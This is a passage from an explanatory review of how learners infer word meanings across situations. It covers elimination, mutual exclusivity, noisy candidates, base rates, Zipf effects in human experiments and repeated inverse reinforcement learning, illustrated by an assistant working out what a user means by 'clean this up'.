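These results still depend on the common confounders being the meanings of common words. They also assume that the learner can instantly update every list whenever it learns a word, which Holehouse and Blythe acknowledge is an idealisation. An assistant that keeps notes on each phrase could do this easily, but one that sees only the current conversation can't, and would have to start again each time someone said "make it sing".

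### Only one way to match phrases with meanings

Holehouse and Blythe also describe the absence of loops as having exactly one way to give each word one of its remaining candidates without using any meaning twice. In graph theory, this is the well-studied problem of whether a graph has only one perfect matching. The graph here links each word to every meaning that is still possible for it, and a perfect matching is a choice of links that pairs each word with one meaning and uses every meaning once. If every meaning has its own word, the true vocabulary is a perfect matching. Any candidate loop provides another, because each word in the loop can take the next word's meaning instead of its own.

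*Computing Unique Maximum Matchings in O(m) time for König-Egerváry Graphs* (Levit and Mandrescu, 2014) states two theorems that apply here. First, a perfect matching is unique exactly when no cycle alternates between links in the matching and links outside it. Such a cycle is the candidate loop again. Second, if a two-sided graph like this one has a unique perfect matching, at least one node on each side has only one link. So whenever the data determine the whole vocabulary, some word has just one candidate left. The learner can settle that word, remove it and its meaning, and find another such word in what remains. A learner that compared every possible vocabulary at once would need just as many instructions to determine the whole vocabulary.

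It could know more along the way, though. Suppose "trim this" and "clean this up" are stuck in a loop, and each could mean length or grammar. A third phrase, "warm it up", could mean length, grammar or politeness. The first two phrases must account for length and grammar between them, so "warm it up" has to mean politeness. Sudoku players reason this way, but the learner in Reisenauer and colleagues' model excludes a meaning only once it knows which word the meaning belongs to. Above the threshold, a single loop between the two most common phrases can therefore delay many others, and an assistant that reasoned like a sudoku player could avoid much of that delay.

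Physicists and mathematicians have studied a closely related problem called planted matching. Someone hides a perfect matching in a graph by adding false links at random, and the task is to recover it. One application is tracking a flock of birds on video by pairing each bird in one frame with itself in the next. Semerjian, Sicuro and Zdeborová (2020), in *Recovery thresholds in the sparse planted matching problem*, analysed a procedure that repeatedly matches any node with a single link, much as the word learner does. It recovers nearly everything if nodes have on average no more than one false link each. Beyond that, it gets stuck on a core in which every node has at least two links. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *The planted matching problem*, proved that if all the links look alike, no other method can recover nearly everything beyond that point.

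The reason is easy to see in terms of words. Let γ be the average number of wrong candidates per word, scattered at random, and let p be the share of words that the learner ends up knowing. It learns a word if all of that word's wrong candidates belong to words it knows. In a large vocabulary this gives

p = e^(−γ(1 − p)),

an equation that also appears in Semerjian and colleagues' analysis. When γ is 1, only 37% of words start out with no wrong candidates, yet the chain reaction goes on to settle almost all the rest. When γ is 1.5, it stops at about 42% of the vocabulary, and when γ is 2, at about 20%.

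The planted matching threshold is different from the one at a\* = 1 − 2/(3W). It limits how much anyone can recover from a fixed set of data, whereas in word learning the data keep coming, and the average number of wrong candidates eventually falls below one in any vocabulary. Still, it gives a useful rule of thumb for an assistant with a fixed history. Mutual exclusivity can resolve the remaining ambiguity if most phrases are already nearly settled, but it helps much less when each phrase has two or three serious rival meanings.

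### Meanings that no phrase names

Mutual exclusivity can rule out a rival meaning only if the user has another phrase for it. Suppose the user never asks for shorter text, perhaps because they prefer to do the cutting themselves. Most drafts are still too long, so "shorten it" remains a sensible reading of "clean this up", and learning other phrases can't rule it out. The assistant again has to wait about 90 drafts. If the same rival affects all 100 of the user's phrases, the assistant again needs 75,000 utterances.

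Work on a similar engineering problem suggests that such gaps can remove much of the benefit of assuming that no two instructions mean the same. Kiah, Vardy and Yao (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for the Bee-Identification Problem*, consider a hive in which each bee carries a barcode, and a blurred photograph of all the barcodes. Decoding the barcodes jointly, so that no two bees get the same one, makes errors much rarer than decoding each one separately. But they cite a follow-up result that when some bees are missing from the photograph, the probability of error falls at the same exponential rate for both methods. A missing bee's barcode is like a meaning without a phrase, because the decoder can no longer assume that every barcode is in use.

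Their algorithm for photographs with erased digits returns the matching if there is only one, and otherwise reports failure. An assistant could do the same. If it knew that two phrases were in a loop, it could ask the user about one of them, and the answer would settle both.

### Phrases that share a meaning

Synonyms cause a worse problem because they make the learner wrong rather than slow. Suppose "clean this up" and "polish this" both mean "correct the grammar", and the assistant has already learned what "clean this up" means. The user then says "polish this" about a long draft with grammar mistakes, so the request could mean "correct the grammar" or "shorten it". The assistant rules out "correct the grammar" because it has already assigned that meaning to "clean this up", and concludes after a single draft that "polish this" means "shorten it".

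The error can spread as quickly as correct learning did, through the same chain reaction. If the assistant hasn't yet settled "trim this", it now removes shortening from that list as well, and a second phrase loses its true meaning. A strict learner would notice only when the user said "polish this" about a draft that nobody could want shorter, which would leave the phrase with no candidates. With a\* at 0.95, that takes 20 uses on average. An assistant that learned each phrase separately would have kept the right meaning on each phrase's list throughout.

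Young children seem to make this assumption about words, even when it rules out the only object in view. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* describes experiments by Markman and Wachtel, published in 1988, in which three-year-olds heard a nonsense word when the only object in front of them was one they could already name. They tended to take the word to mean a part or attribute of the object. An assistant that did the same might decide that "polish this" meant a narrower edit, such as fixing the punctuation, which would at least be closer to what the user wanted.

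AI models don't all make the assumption to the same degree. *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (2025) reports tests of neural networks that learn to link spoken words with pictures. As in the classic test with children, the bias is a preference for matching a new word with the unfamiliar picture. Models trained on two languages, so that objects had more than one name, usually showed a weaker bias than models trained on one, although the results weren't consistent. A weaker bias is better for a system that has to handle synonyms. But small models that match words to pictures are weak evidence about how a chatbot treats "polish this".

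An assistant has a further difficulty because, unlike the simulated learner, it already knows plain English. Since "make it shorter" obviously means "shorten it", a strict rule would exclude shortening as a meaning of "clean this up" before the user had sent anything. The same rule would also exclude correcting the grammar, which is what the user means, because "correct the grammar" is plain English too. Almost every vague instruction has a plain synonym, so an assistant can't safely apply mutual exclusivity to the language as a whole.

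The assistant can apply a weaker version of this assumption to one person's habits. If a user has often typed "make it shorter" when a draft was too long, that is some evidence that "clean this up" means something else, so the assistant can lower the odds of shortening without ruling it out. The designers of SHRDLURN, a game in which a computer learns a player's own commands, used a similar soft preference. If a user means the same thing by "clean this up" and "correct the grammar", the assistant would learn this more slowly, but later drafts could still correct it.

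## When the intended meaning is sometimes not among the candidates

The results on elimination and mutual exclusivity assume that the learner considers the intended meaning every time. An assistant won't always manage that. It may read a draft whose only mistake is a subtle one and see nothing wrong with the grammar, or it may get a page of bullet points and think only of layout. Let γ be the share of uses in which the assistant overlooks the intended meaning. (Liu and Dietterich use the same letter for the ambiguity degree, which is something else.)

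Independent elimination fails even when γ is small. If the assistant overlooks grammar in 5 drafts out of 100, the chance that grammar is still on its list is 0.36 after 20 drafts and about 0.01 after 90. In the running example, "shorten it" has the same chances, because shortening is implausible in 5 drafts out of 100. So the assistant is as likely to discard the right answer first as the wrong one. If γ is 0.01 and the oversights are unrelated to a draft's length, the assistant still discards the right answer before the wrong one, or on the same draft, about one time in six. Eventually it discards both, and Blythe and colleagues point out that a strict learner would then have to conclude that the word has no meaning.

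### How many omissions counting can tolerate

When the learner counts how often each meaning appears, a meaning that is absent once misses out on a point but remains a candidate. Tilles and Fontanari (2012), in *Critical behavior in a cross-situational lexicon learning scenario*, worked out the limits of this tolerance. Their model has N words and N objects, and each word names one object. Each time the learner hears a word, it sees C objects, including the intended one, but with probability γ it instead sees C wrong objects. The learner gives a point to every object it sees and picks the one with the most points for that word, breaking ties at random.

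The intended object appears on a share 1 − γ of occasions. When it is there, the N − 1 wrong objects share the other C − 1 places, and when it isn't, they share all C. A particular wrong object therefore appears on a share

(1 − γ)(C − 1)/(N − 1) + γC/(N − 1)

of occasions. The two shares are equal at the critical noise level,

γc = 1 − C/N.

With five objects and two in view, γc is 0.6. If γ is 0.5, the intended object appears on 50% of occasions and each wrong one on 37.5%, so the learner's error rate falls towards zero as evidence accumulates. If γ is 0.7, the intended object appears on 30% of occasions and each wrong one on 42.5%, so the error rate rises towards 100%, which is worse than the 80% from random guessing. At exactly 0.6, the error rate stays at 80% because all five objects are equally likely to appear and the learner gains no information about which one is intended.

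It takes time to tell whether the learner will succeed. After one occasion the error rate is 75% with γ at 0.5 and 85% with γ at 0.7. Halving the distance between γ and the threshold quadruples the time needed. Near the threshold, the learner can also be right for a long time and then lose the answer. Tilles and Fontanari found that at γc the unbroken runs of correct answers have no typical length, since the probability of a run of length n falls only as n^(−3/2). An assistant near the threshold might correctly fix the grammar for months and then start shortening the text instead.

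The threshold for mutual exclusivity separates fast learning from slow, but learners on both sides eventually learn every word. A counting learner above γc never does, and more evidence only makes it more certain of a wrong answer. Tilles and Fontanari left open whether mutual exclusivity would change this. *Reinforcement and inference in cross-situational word learning* (2013) adds that nobody had yet tested γc on people.

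Tilles and Fontanari note in *Minimal model of associative learning for cross-situational lexicon acquisition* (2012) that, when there are no omissions, counting gives the same answers as elimination, because a wrong meaning can tie with the right one only if it has been plausible every time. They also write that γc limits cross-situational learning whatever method the learner uses. That is right at γc itself, where there is nothing to learn from. Above γc, a learner that knew γ could pick the object it saw *least* often, but a learner would rarely have grounds for doing so.

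A learner can succeed even if it misses the intended meaning most of the time. With 100 objects and five in view, γc is 0.95. Blythe and colleagues also simulated a learner with 100 possible meanings, which could succeed even when it considered the intended one in fewer than half of the uses. They conclude that the intended meaning only has to be the most likely one in the long run. But in their simulation, making the intended meaning less frequent made all the other meanings less frequent in the same proportion, so none could become more frequent than the intended one.

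### One common rival lowers the limit

Neither of Tilles and Fontanari's 2012 papers treats confounders that differ in frequency, but the law of large numbers is enough to extend the analysis to them. Over many uses of "clean this up", the share in which the assistant considers grammar approaches 1 − γ, and the share in which shortening is plausible approaches a\*. An assistant that counts picks the meaning with the larger share, so it wrongly settles on shortening whenever a\* is greater than 1 − γ.

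Suppose shortening is plausible in 90% of drafts and the assistant overlooks grammar in 20%. After 100 drafts, grammar has about 80 points and shortening about 90. If the oversights are independent of length, shortening has a 97% chance of being ahead by then, and its lead keeps growing with more drafts.

| Share of drafts in which the assistant overlooks grammar | Drafts until grammar is ahead with 99% probability (a\* = 0.9) |
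|---|---|
| 0 | 44 |
| 5% | About 300 |
| 8% | About 2,200 |
| 10% | Never, because neither reading gets a lasting lead |
| 20% | Never, because shortening wins |

With 100 equally common meanings and five candidates per draft, the assistant could overlook the intended meaning nearly 95% of the time and still learn it. If one wrong meaning appears among the candidates 90% of the time, that limit falls to 10%. If the assistant never overlooked the intended meaning, that wrong meaning would only make learning take ten times as long. The assistant can learn despite either a frequent wrong meaning or occasional oversights, but the two together can make its error permanent.

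Blythe and colleagues give a reason to expect that ordinary words mostly avoid this problem. Languages adapt to the people who learn them, and a word whose meaning learners couldn't infer would come to mean something else. One user's habits of phrasing haven't been shaped in this way. But the user may well adapt faster than a language does, by switching from "clean this up" to "fix the grammar".

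Partial-label learning has a version of the same condition. *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies lists of labels that omit the right one at a rate γ. The method treats every label on a list alike by averaging the training loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) over all of them. The paper proves that this works, under some further assumptions, if the right label "dominates", meaning that it earns more points across the lists than any wrong label. A label earns half a point for being on a list of two, a fifth for being on a list of five, and so on.

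If the wrong labels appear uniformly at random, the condition is that γ is below one half. This agrees with 1 − C/N, because the average list then holds about half of all the labels. In another of their settings, annotators first mistake the right label for a different one and then build the list around the mistake. Here too, the method tolerates fewer mistakes when they concentrate on one wrong label. It tolerates mistakes in up to 90% of cases if there are ten labels and annotators are equally likely to pick any of the wrong ones, but only 50% if they always pick the same wrong label.

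The choice of loss also matters. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, has no upper limit, so a classifier that is confident of the right label is penalized very heavily whenever a list omits it. Strict elimination is even more extreme, because a single omission outweighs everything else. In one test, Lv and colleagues swapped the right label for a random wrong one 30% of the time and then added more wrong labels. An image classifier trained on these lists reached 53% accuracy with cross-entropy and 72% with a loss that has an upper limit.

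Shi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Unreliable Partial Label Learning with Recursive Separation*, instead first try to separate the reliable lists from the unreliable ones. Unreliable lists can come from models as well as from careless people. *Efficient Vocabulary-Free Fine-Grained Visual Recognition in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a system that builds its lists from the output of a language model that can read images, and these lists may also lack the right label.

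### Correcting for base rates

Counting includes only the times when the user says "clean this up". If the user's drafts are nearly always too long, whatever the user asks for, their length is not evidence of what that phrase means.

Suppose the assistant considers shortening plausible on 90% of occasions, whatever the user says. It considers grammar plausible on 80% of the occasions when the user says "clean this up", but on only 10% of the others. Counting how often each meaning occurs with the phrase favors shortening, by 90 to 80. If the assistant instead divides each meaning's frequency with the phrase by its frequency without it, shortening scores 0.9/0.9 = 1 and grammar scores 0.8/0.1 = 8. Grammar, the right meaning, wins easily, although a\* is still above 1 − γ.

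Using the ratio alone can favor rare meanings too much. If "translate it into French" is plausible on 1% of the phrase's uses and 0.1% of other occasions, its ratio is 10, which ranks it above grammar. The assistant must also account for the 99% of uses in which translation made no sense. It could assume that the phrase's true meaning is among the candidates on 80% of its uses, while every other meaning appears at its usual rate. It would then reject translation almost immediately, and the odds of grammar over shortening would grow about fourfold per use on average.

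Corrections of this kind don't help when the rival meaning is plausible mainly when the user gives that one instruction. Suppose the user says "clean this up" only about long reports and sends short messages with every other request. Shortening is then plausible for 90% of the uses of "clean this up" and, say, 10% of other requests, so shortening scores 9 and grammar scores 8. The more careful calculation also prefers shortening. Shortening fits the pattern expected of the intended meaning, so the assistant needs another kind of evidence, such as the user's complaint about a shortened report.

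The case for base rates is weaker in real recordings than in this arithmetic. On the mother–infant videos that Frank and colleagues used, conditional probabilities, which correct for how common a word or object is, did hardly better than raw counts. Both had an F score of about 0.1, a measure that combines accuracy and completeness and has a maximum of 1. Frank and colleagues' own model scored 0.55.

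Frank and colleagues attribute much of that gain to two abilities, though their test was small. Their model can leave out words that have no consistent referent and, unlike strict elimination, it can treat an utterance as referring to nothing in view. If a mother says "pig" when there is no pig, the model lowers the probability that "pig" means pig by some factor, and later occasions can raise it again.

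Nematzadeh, Beekhuizen and colleagues (2018), in *Calculating Probabilities Simplifies Word Learning*, found that how well a model learns word meanings depends on how it calculates probabilities. They trained several models on 20,000 utterances of real speech to children, paired with artificial scenes, and scored how close the learned meanings came to the correct ones. A model based on weighted counts scored 0.83. Making the possible meanings compete for each word didn't improve that score. Making the words in an utterance compete for each meaning raised it to 0.96, because the model could then use what it knew about the other words. If a user writes "trim this and clean it up", an assistant that already knows "trim" can match shortening to that word and look for another meaning for "clean it up".

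The advantage mostly disappeared when Nematzadeh and colleagues added meanings to the scenes that no word in the utterance referred to. Those scenes are closer to what an assistant faces when a user gives it a three-word instruction and a draft that could be improved in a dozen ways.

### Starting from the wrong odds

Some of the user's intents can also be more common than others, whatever the phrase. A Bayesian learner represents this with a prior, the probability it gives each meaning before seeing any evidence. It then multiplies the odds by the strength of each new observation.

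Suppose the assistant starts with odds of 99 to 1 that "clean this up" means shortening the text, but the user wants the grammar fixed. If each observation favours grammar by 2 to 1, seven observations multiply the odds of grammar by 128, which makes it the more likely meaning. After fourteen, the assistant is more than 99% sure of it. Even starting odds of 9,999 to 1 take only fourteen observations to overturn, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the odds.

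A lopsided prior is a much less serious problem than a rival meaning that is nearly always plausible. The prior adds a fixed number to the observations the learner needs, whereas such a rival multiplies that number by making most observations nearly uninformative.

If the assistant gives grammar a prior probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. The assistant can also go wrong by misjudging how often it overlooks the intended meaning. Assuming that it never does amounts to strict elimination, and even a small non-zero rate can be too low. Suppose it considers grammar on 80% of the phrase's uses and 70% of other occasions, while shortening is plausible on 90% of both. If it correctly assumes that it overlooks the intended meaning 20% of the time, it slowly settles on grammar. If it assumes 1%, each oversight counts so heavily against grammar that it settles on shortening.

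A prior over intents is most useful when evidence is scarce. Frank and colleagues made all intents equally likely in their main model. In an earlier version, *A Bayesian Framework for Cross-Situational Word-Learning*, they also gave the model cues to what the mother was talking about, such as where she and the infant were looking and what they were touching. The model learned how informative each cue was, allowing for how often it occurred by chance. The cues didn't improve the F score when the model had all the utterances, but they raised it from 0.37 to 0.43 when it had only half. The psychologist Anne Fernald and her coauthors built a prior from the conversation itself, based on the observation that utterances close together in time tend to be about the same thing.

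The prior matters most with rare phrases like "make it sing". If 99 out of 100 people who say "clean this up" want shorter text, the assistant should start by assuming that, though the other person will get several wrong drafts.

However, the prior has to describe what people mean when they use the phrase, not what people want in general, since many people who want shorter text ask for it directly.

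The assistant must also apply the prior only once. If it keeps no record between drafts, it starts from 99 to 1 every time. A single observation brings the odds down to 99 to 2, so it shortens the draft and does the same with the next hundred. Recording its own guesses instead of the evidence would be worse, because after a hundred drafts the record would contain a hundred cases of "clean this up" meaning "shorten it".

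## What people do when some meanings are much more common

Adults in the laboratory learn words at least as well when words and confounders follow Zipf's law as when everything is equally common, and they usually learn better. This is so even though a learner who treats each word separately should struggle under Zipf's law.

Most of the experiments copy a design from *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics* (Yu and Smith, 2007). Yu and Smith asked 38 students to learn invented names for unusual objects, such as a canister and a rasp. Each screen showed two, three or four objects while a synthetic voice spoke their names in an order that gave no clue to which name belonged to which object. The students heard each of 18 words six times in under six minutes, then tried to pick the right picture for each word from four options.

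Just before the test, many of the students told the experimenters they were sure they knew none of the words. The students averaged more than 16 words right with two objects per screen, more than 13 with three, and almost 10 with four. Guessing would average 4.5.

The confounders in this experiment were weak. Even with four objects on the screen, a wrong object that appeared with a word at all did so in only about a quarter of the word's uses on average. In a second experiment, Yu and Smith strengthened the confounders by cutting the vocabulary to nine words, so the same objects kept appearing together. Students learned 5.5 of the nine words after hearing each one 12 times, while students who heard each of 18 words only six times learned 9.5. The second group learned nearly as large a share of the words from half as many uses per word.

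These scores don't prove that the students compared occasions. *Detailed behavioral analysis as a window into cross-situational word learning* (2019) describes an objection by Kenny Smith and two colleagues that another process could have produced them. Suppose a student remembers only one screen for each word and, at the test, rules out any picture that wasn't on it. The right picture is never ruled out, and with four objects per screen, each wrong one remains with probability 3/17. That student would average about 13.6 words out of 18, well above what the real students scored.

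### Zipf's law in the laboratory

In the standard experiment, every word and every picture appears equally often, as Roembke and McMurray (2021) point out in *Multiple components of statistical word learning are resource dependent*. In real speech to children, some words are much more common than others. Lavi-Rotbain and Arnon (2023) found in *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* that word frequencies in this speech follow Zipf's law in all 15 languages they examined, even when only nouns are counted.

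Hendrickson and Perfors (2019), in *Cross-situational learning in a Zipfian environment*, compared the two situations directly, with 597 people recruited online. Khoe, Perfors and Hendrickson (2019), in *Modeling individual performance in cross-situational word learning*, set out the design:

| Experiment | Words | Objects per screen | Word presentations | People with equal frequencies | People with Zipf frequencies |
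|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 108 | 48 | 72 |
| 2 | 32 | 4 | 244 | 79 | 161 |
| 3 | 32 | 1 | 244 | 74 | 163 |

When a screen showed several objects, participants guessed which one each word named, without feedback. At the test, they saw all the objects at once and chose one for each word. Zipf frequencies didn't impair learning and usually improved it. Hendrickson and Perfors conclude that the uneven frequencies help people work out what the other words on the screen mean.

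A small example shows how that could happen. Suppose a ball is in 38 of 40 scenes, a cup is in 10, and someone names every object in every scene. The ball is then present for at least eight of the ten uses of "cup", so it is a serious confounder. But the cup is present for at most ten of the 38 uses of "ball", so a learner soon finds out what "ball" means and can rule out the ball as the meaning of "cup". A candidate loop between the two words would break the first time someone said "ball" with no cup in the scene.

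So the result doesn't contradict the models. Vogt's simulated learner couldn't use one word to learn another. Reisenauer and colleagues' learner with mutual exclusivity could, and it was fast for the same reason as in the example. The experiments also gave every object a name, which is the favourable case, so they don't show how people cope with a common confounder that has no name, such as shortening for a user who never asks for it.

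### Other possible reasons for the advantage

Part of the disagreement could come from what each side measures. The models calculate how long it takes to learn every word, while Hendrickson and Perfors stopped after a fixed number of presentations and counted correct answers. Khoe and colleagues used 28 words and 240 presentations in a near-replication. With those numbers, each word comes up eight or nine times if all are equally frequent, while under an exact Zipf law the six most common words come up at least ten times each. Someone who needed ten uses to learn a word would learn none from the equal list and six from the Zipf list. Yet the same person would need about 1,100 presentations to learn the whole Zipf list and only 280 to learn the equal one.

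An advantage of that kind shouldn't depend on ambiguity, so it should appear just as readily with one object per screen. Hendrickson and Perfors tested learning without ambiguity in their third experiment, and they credited disambiguation based on the whole series of experiments. But no participant continued until they knew every word, so the prediction about total learning time remains untested.

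Wolters, Lavi-Rotbain and Arnon (2023), in *Zipfian distributions facilitate learning novel word-referent mappings*, taught children names for objects one at a time, so there was nothing to disambiguate. The children still learned more when some words were much more common than others, and they did better even on the rare words. A need to hear each word some minimum number of times can't explain that, and neither can ruling out objects on the screen that already have names. Wolters and colleagues favour the idea that people learn better from a more predictable sequence. Predictability may also explain some of the adults' advantage.

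Some evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that common words help with rarer ones. Matas, Arnon and Siegelman (2026), in *Anchoring and the learnability advantage of Zipfian distributions*, measured how often each English word follows a very common word in recorded speech to children. Adults recognised words with more of these "anchors" faster, even after allowing for each word's frequency, length and the age at which people learn it. But this is a correlation, and recognising a word quickly is not the same as working out what it means.

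In a review of this literature, *The Skewed Learning Advantage Effect of Cross-Situational Word Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the Zipf advantage to mutual exclusivity, with the common words as anchors. How far people assume mutual exclusivity depends on who they are and on the task. The paper reports that people who speak one language are more likely than bilinguals to expect one meaning per word, and that bilinguals are better at keeping several possible pairings in mind. Tilles and Fontanari (2013) fitted a learning model to people's results and found that inference, including mutual exclusivity, dominated in experiments where a single occasion was enough to identify the object.

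### Tallies or a single guess

This leaves open what people store. In a 2011 experimental study, Smith and colleagues concluded that people rigorously eliminate meanings when there are few candidates, but fall back on something like counting when there are many or when uses of different words are mixed together.

The psychologists Lila Gleitman and John Trueswell and their colleagues think people don't keep a list at all. In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) showed adults 40-second clips of parents talking to their infants. The clips were silent except for a beep where the parent had said a particular common word. For 90% of the clips, fewer than a third of the viewers could guess the word. Only 7% of the clips were clear enough for at least half of the viewers to guess it.

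Medina and colleagues then replaced the beeps with invented words and showed five clips for each. When the one clear clip came first, 66% of guesses were right immediately and 41% were still right at the fifth clip. People who saw the clear clip third or last did significantly worse at the end, despite seeing the same five clips. Someone keeping a full tally would have made the same final guess whatever the order.

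*Propose but verify* (Trueswell, Medina and colleagues, 2013) describes a simpler procedure that would produce this result. The learner picks one meaning, keeps it as long as it stays plausible, and otherwise drops it and picks again, without remembering the alternatives.

To test this, researchers looked at what people do after a mistake. Fifteen students heard 12 invented words five times each, and each time guessed which of five objects on the screen the word meant. After a correct guess, their next guess for that word was right nearly half the time. After a wrong guess, their next guess was right 20% of the time, which is chance, even though the right object had been on the screen both times. They also didn't look at the right object any longer than at the others.

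Another 63 students still performed close to chance after a wrong guess, even with only two objects per screen, when the one they hadn't chosen should have been easy to remember. They were slightly above chance on two of the four occasions, which Trueswell and colleagues suspect was a fluke. Still, average accuracy among those who had two objects every time rose from 50% to 90% over the five occasions. A smooth group curve can therefore come from individuals who jump from wrong to right, so the curve alone can't settle the dispute, as Yurovsky and Frank (2014) explain in *An Integrative Account of Constraints on Cross-Situational Learning*. Trueswell and colleagues complain that Smith and colleagues never tried fitting a single-guess model to the mixed-word data in their 2011 study.

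Khoe and colleagues fitted a single-guess model and a model that tracks how often every word and object occur together to data from over 1,500 people, including those from the Zipf experiments. When screens showed several objects, the tracking model fitted better for 97% of people, whether or not the words were equally common. When screens showed one object, the single-guess model fitted better for 68%.

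That comparison is less decisive than it looks because it used only people's answers in the final test, while the best evidence for single guesses is in the order of answers during training. Khoe and colleagues also concede that their single-guess model may have been too rigid, since it allows only two strengths of memory, one for a new guess and one for a confirmed guess.

Other experiments suggest that people keep more than one guess but less than a full tally. *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning* (2025), an eye-tracking study, describes an earlier experiment in which Yurovsky and coauthors retrained people on words they had apparently failed to learn. New words were easier to learn when they appeared with these failed words, so people must have retained something about the failed words. Zhang, Yurovsky and Yu (2021) used a guessing task like Medina's with scenes filmed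 from a first-person viewpoint, and argue in *Cross-situational learning from ambiguous egocentric input is a continuous process* that learning there was gradual. Yurovsky and Frank propose a mixture of the two accounts. A favourite guess with a weaker memory of the alternatives would fit most of these results.

### What each account predicts for a frequent rival

Suppose "clean this up" always means fixing grammar, shortening is also plausible for 95 drafts in 100, and no third reading comes up. Someone who holds a single guess has an even chance of starting with grammar. If they start with shortening, they keep that guess until a draft rules it out, such as a two-line message, which takes 20 drafts on average. They then switch to grammar for good. Someone who counts how often each reading fits also depends on that draft, because the two readings stay tied until it arrives.

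When there are more readings, the single guesser falls behind because they don't remember rejecting shortening. If each draft also suggests two readings that never recur, they go back to shortening about a third of the time before they find grammar. Starting from shortening, they need about 32 drafts on average instead of 20.

The two accounts differ most when the learner sometimes overlooks the intended meaning. Let shortening be plausible for 90 drafts in 100, with grammar the only other reading and the oversights unrelated to length. The long-run results are:

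| Share of drafts in which the learner overlooks grammar | Learner who counts | Learner who holds one guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always right | Always right |
| 5% | Always right | Right about 68% of the time |
| 20% | Always wrong | Right about 31% of the time |

The single guesser never settles on one answer, because any oversight can make them drop the right answer and any short draft can lead them back to it. This makes them less reliable than a counter when oversights are rare, but keeps them from becoming permanently wrong when oversights are common.

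None of the experiments on single guesses tests this. Trueswell and colleagues allowed a wrong object to appear in at most two of a word's five uses, and the right object was always there. Yu and Smith did check whether students preferred wrong pictures that had often appeared with the word, and found little sign of it. Students chose a wrong picture 8% of the time if it had appeared in half of the word's uses, and 16% of the time if it had never appeared with the word. But wrong pictures that appeared that often were rare, and Yu and Smith warn against concluding that they don't matter.

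Either column of the table could describe an assistant, depending on its notes. If it records only that "clean this up" means "shorten", and replaces that entry whenever a draft doesn't fit, it keeps one guess at a time, however much memory it has.

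## Inferring a person's goals from behaviour across many tasks

If the assistant can watch the user edit, it no longer has to rely on the words "clean this up". When a draft is both too long and full of errors, that instruction could mean shortening it or correcting it, and the user's own edits can show which one they meant.

Different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A user who rewrites a rambling, ungrammatical sentence as a short, correct one may care about grammar, length or both. The theory of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) explains when more examples help to tell such goals apart.

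### Why one task is not enough

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a maze in which an agent takes a shortest path to a square x, wherever it starts. The obvious explanation is that only x is rewarding. Another is that a second square, y, carries a smaller reward, so the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. In this maze, the agent would behave the same way under both explanations.

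Other mazes can separate the two explanations. With the walls in different places, the agent's route shows that y has some value to it. In another maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which roughly indicates how much y is worth compared with x.

Some ambiguity remains in every maze, but it is mostly harmless. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four squares represent the same goals as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and treat it as a matter of units. They call the ambiguity about y experimental unidentifiability, because the right experiments can remove it.

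They also measured how much uncertainty remains when goals are inferred from a single maze. In their simulations, one square of a 10-by-10 grid was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best of many attempts to recover these values from one maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

### How further tasks shrink the set

The behaviour observed in each task is optimal under some set of possible rewards. After several tasks, only the rewards in every set remain. This is the same independent elimination as before, with rewards in place of meanings, and the same formula gives the number of tasks needed to rule out the wrong rewards.

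Let a be the share of tasks in which a wrong reward prescribes the same behaviour as the true one. If the tasks arrive independently, the probability that the wrong reward fits all n demonstrations is aⁿ. At a = 0.99, this probability falls to 1% after 459 tasks, the same number as for a confounder. At a = 1, the two rewards prescribe the same behaviour in every task, so more demonstrations can't distinguish them.

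Exact rewards can be harder to learn than word meanings. A word can have infinitely many confounders and still be learnable, provided the most common one is sometimes absent. With rewards there is usually no most common confounder, because rewards can vary continuously. A reward that values grammar ten times as much as brevity agrees on nearly every draft with one that values it 10.001 times as much, and agrees even more often with rewards whose ratios are closer to ten. A learner that had to find the exact reward might therefore never finish, although the remaining candidates would hardly differ in what they recommend.

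The number of tasks needed also depends on how much each one reveals. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that chooses better actions more often than worse ones. With ten situations and four possible actions in each, an observer has 40 rewards to find. How often the agent chooses each action gives three independent numbers per situation, or 30 in all. That leaves ten numbers undetermined, however long the observer watches.

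The missing numbers are the values the agent places on being in each situation. Without them, an observer can't tell whether the agent likes an action for its own sake or because of where it leads. These two explanations predict different behaviour in a second environment where the same actions lead elsewhere. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Observing a second agent with the same rewards but more patience can sometimes work too.

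Two environments are enough because how often the agent picks each action shows how strongly it prefers one to another, whereas an agent that always picks the best action shows only the order of its preferences. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the measured frequencies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

### Counting mistakes instead

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how often an agent will disappoint a person over a long series of tasks. The person has a fixed reward θ⋆, which the agent doesn't know, and each task adds its own known reward R. The person wants the agent to maximise θ⋆ + R. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ⋆ includes the courtesy of not boxing in neighbouring cars.

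In each task, the agent proposes a way of acting. If the proposal is within a tolerance ε of the best possible, the person shows the agent nothing. Otherwise, the proposal counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what the agent should have done.

For an assistant, θ⋆ could consist of two numbers between −1 and 1, one for how much the user values correct grammar and one for brevity. Every candidate reward is then a point in a square. The algorithm works like this:

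1. The agent draws an ellipse round the square and acts as if the point at its centre were the true reward.
2. As long as the user is satisfied, the ellipse stays the same.
3. After a mistake, the agent knows that θ⋆ ranks the user's revision above its own. The centre doesn't, or the agent would have chosen that revision itself. A line through the centre therefore has θ⋆ on one side, and the agent discards the other side.
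4. The agent draws the smallest ellipse that encloses the remaining half, and carries on from its centre.

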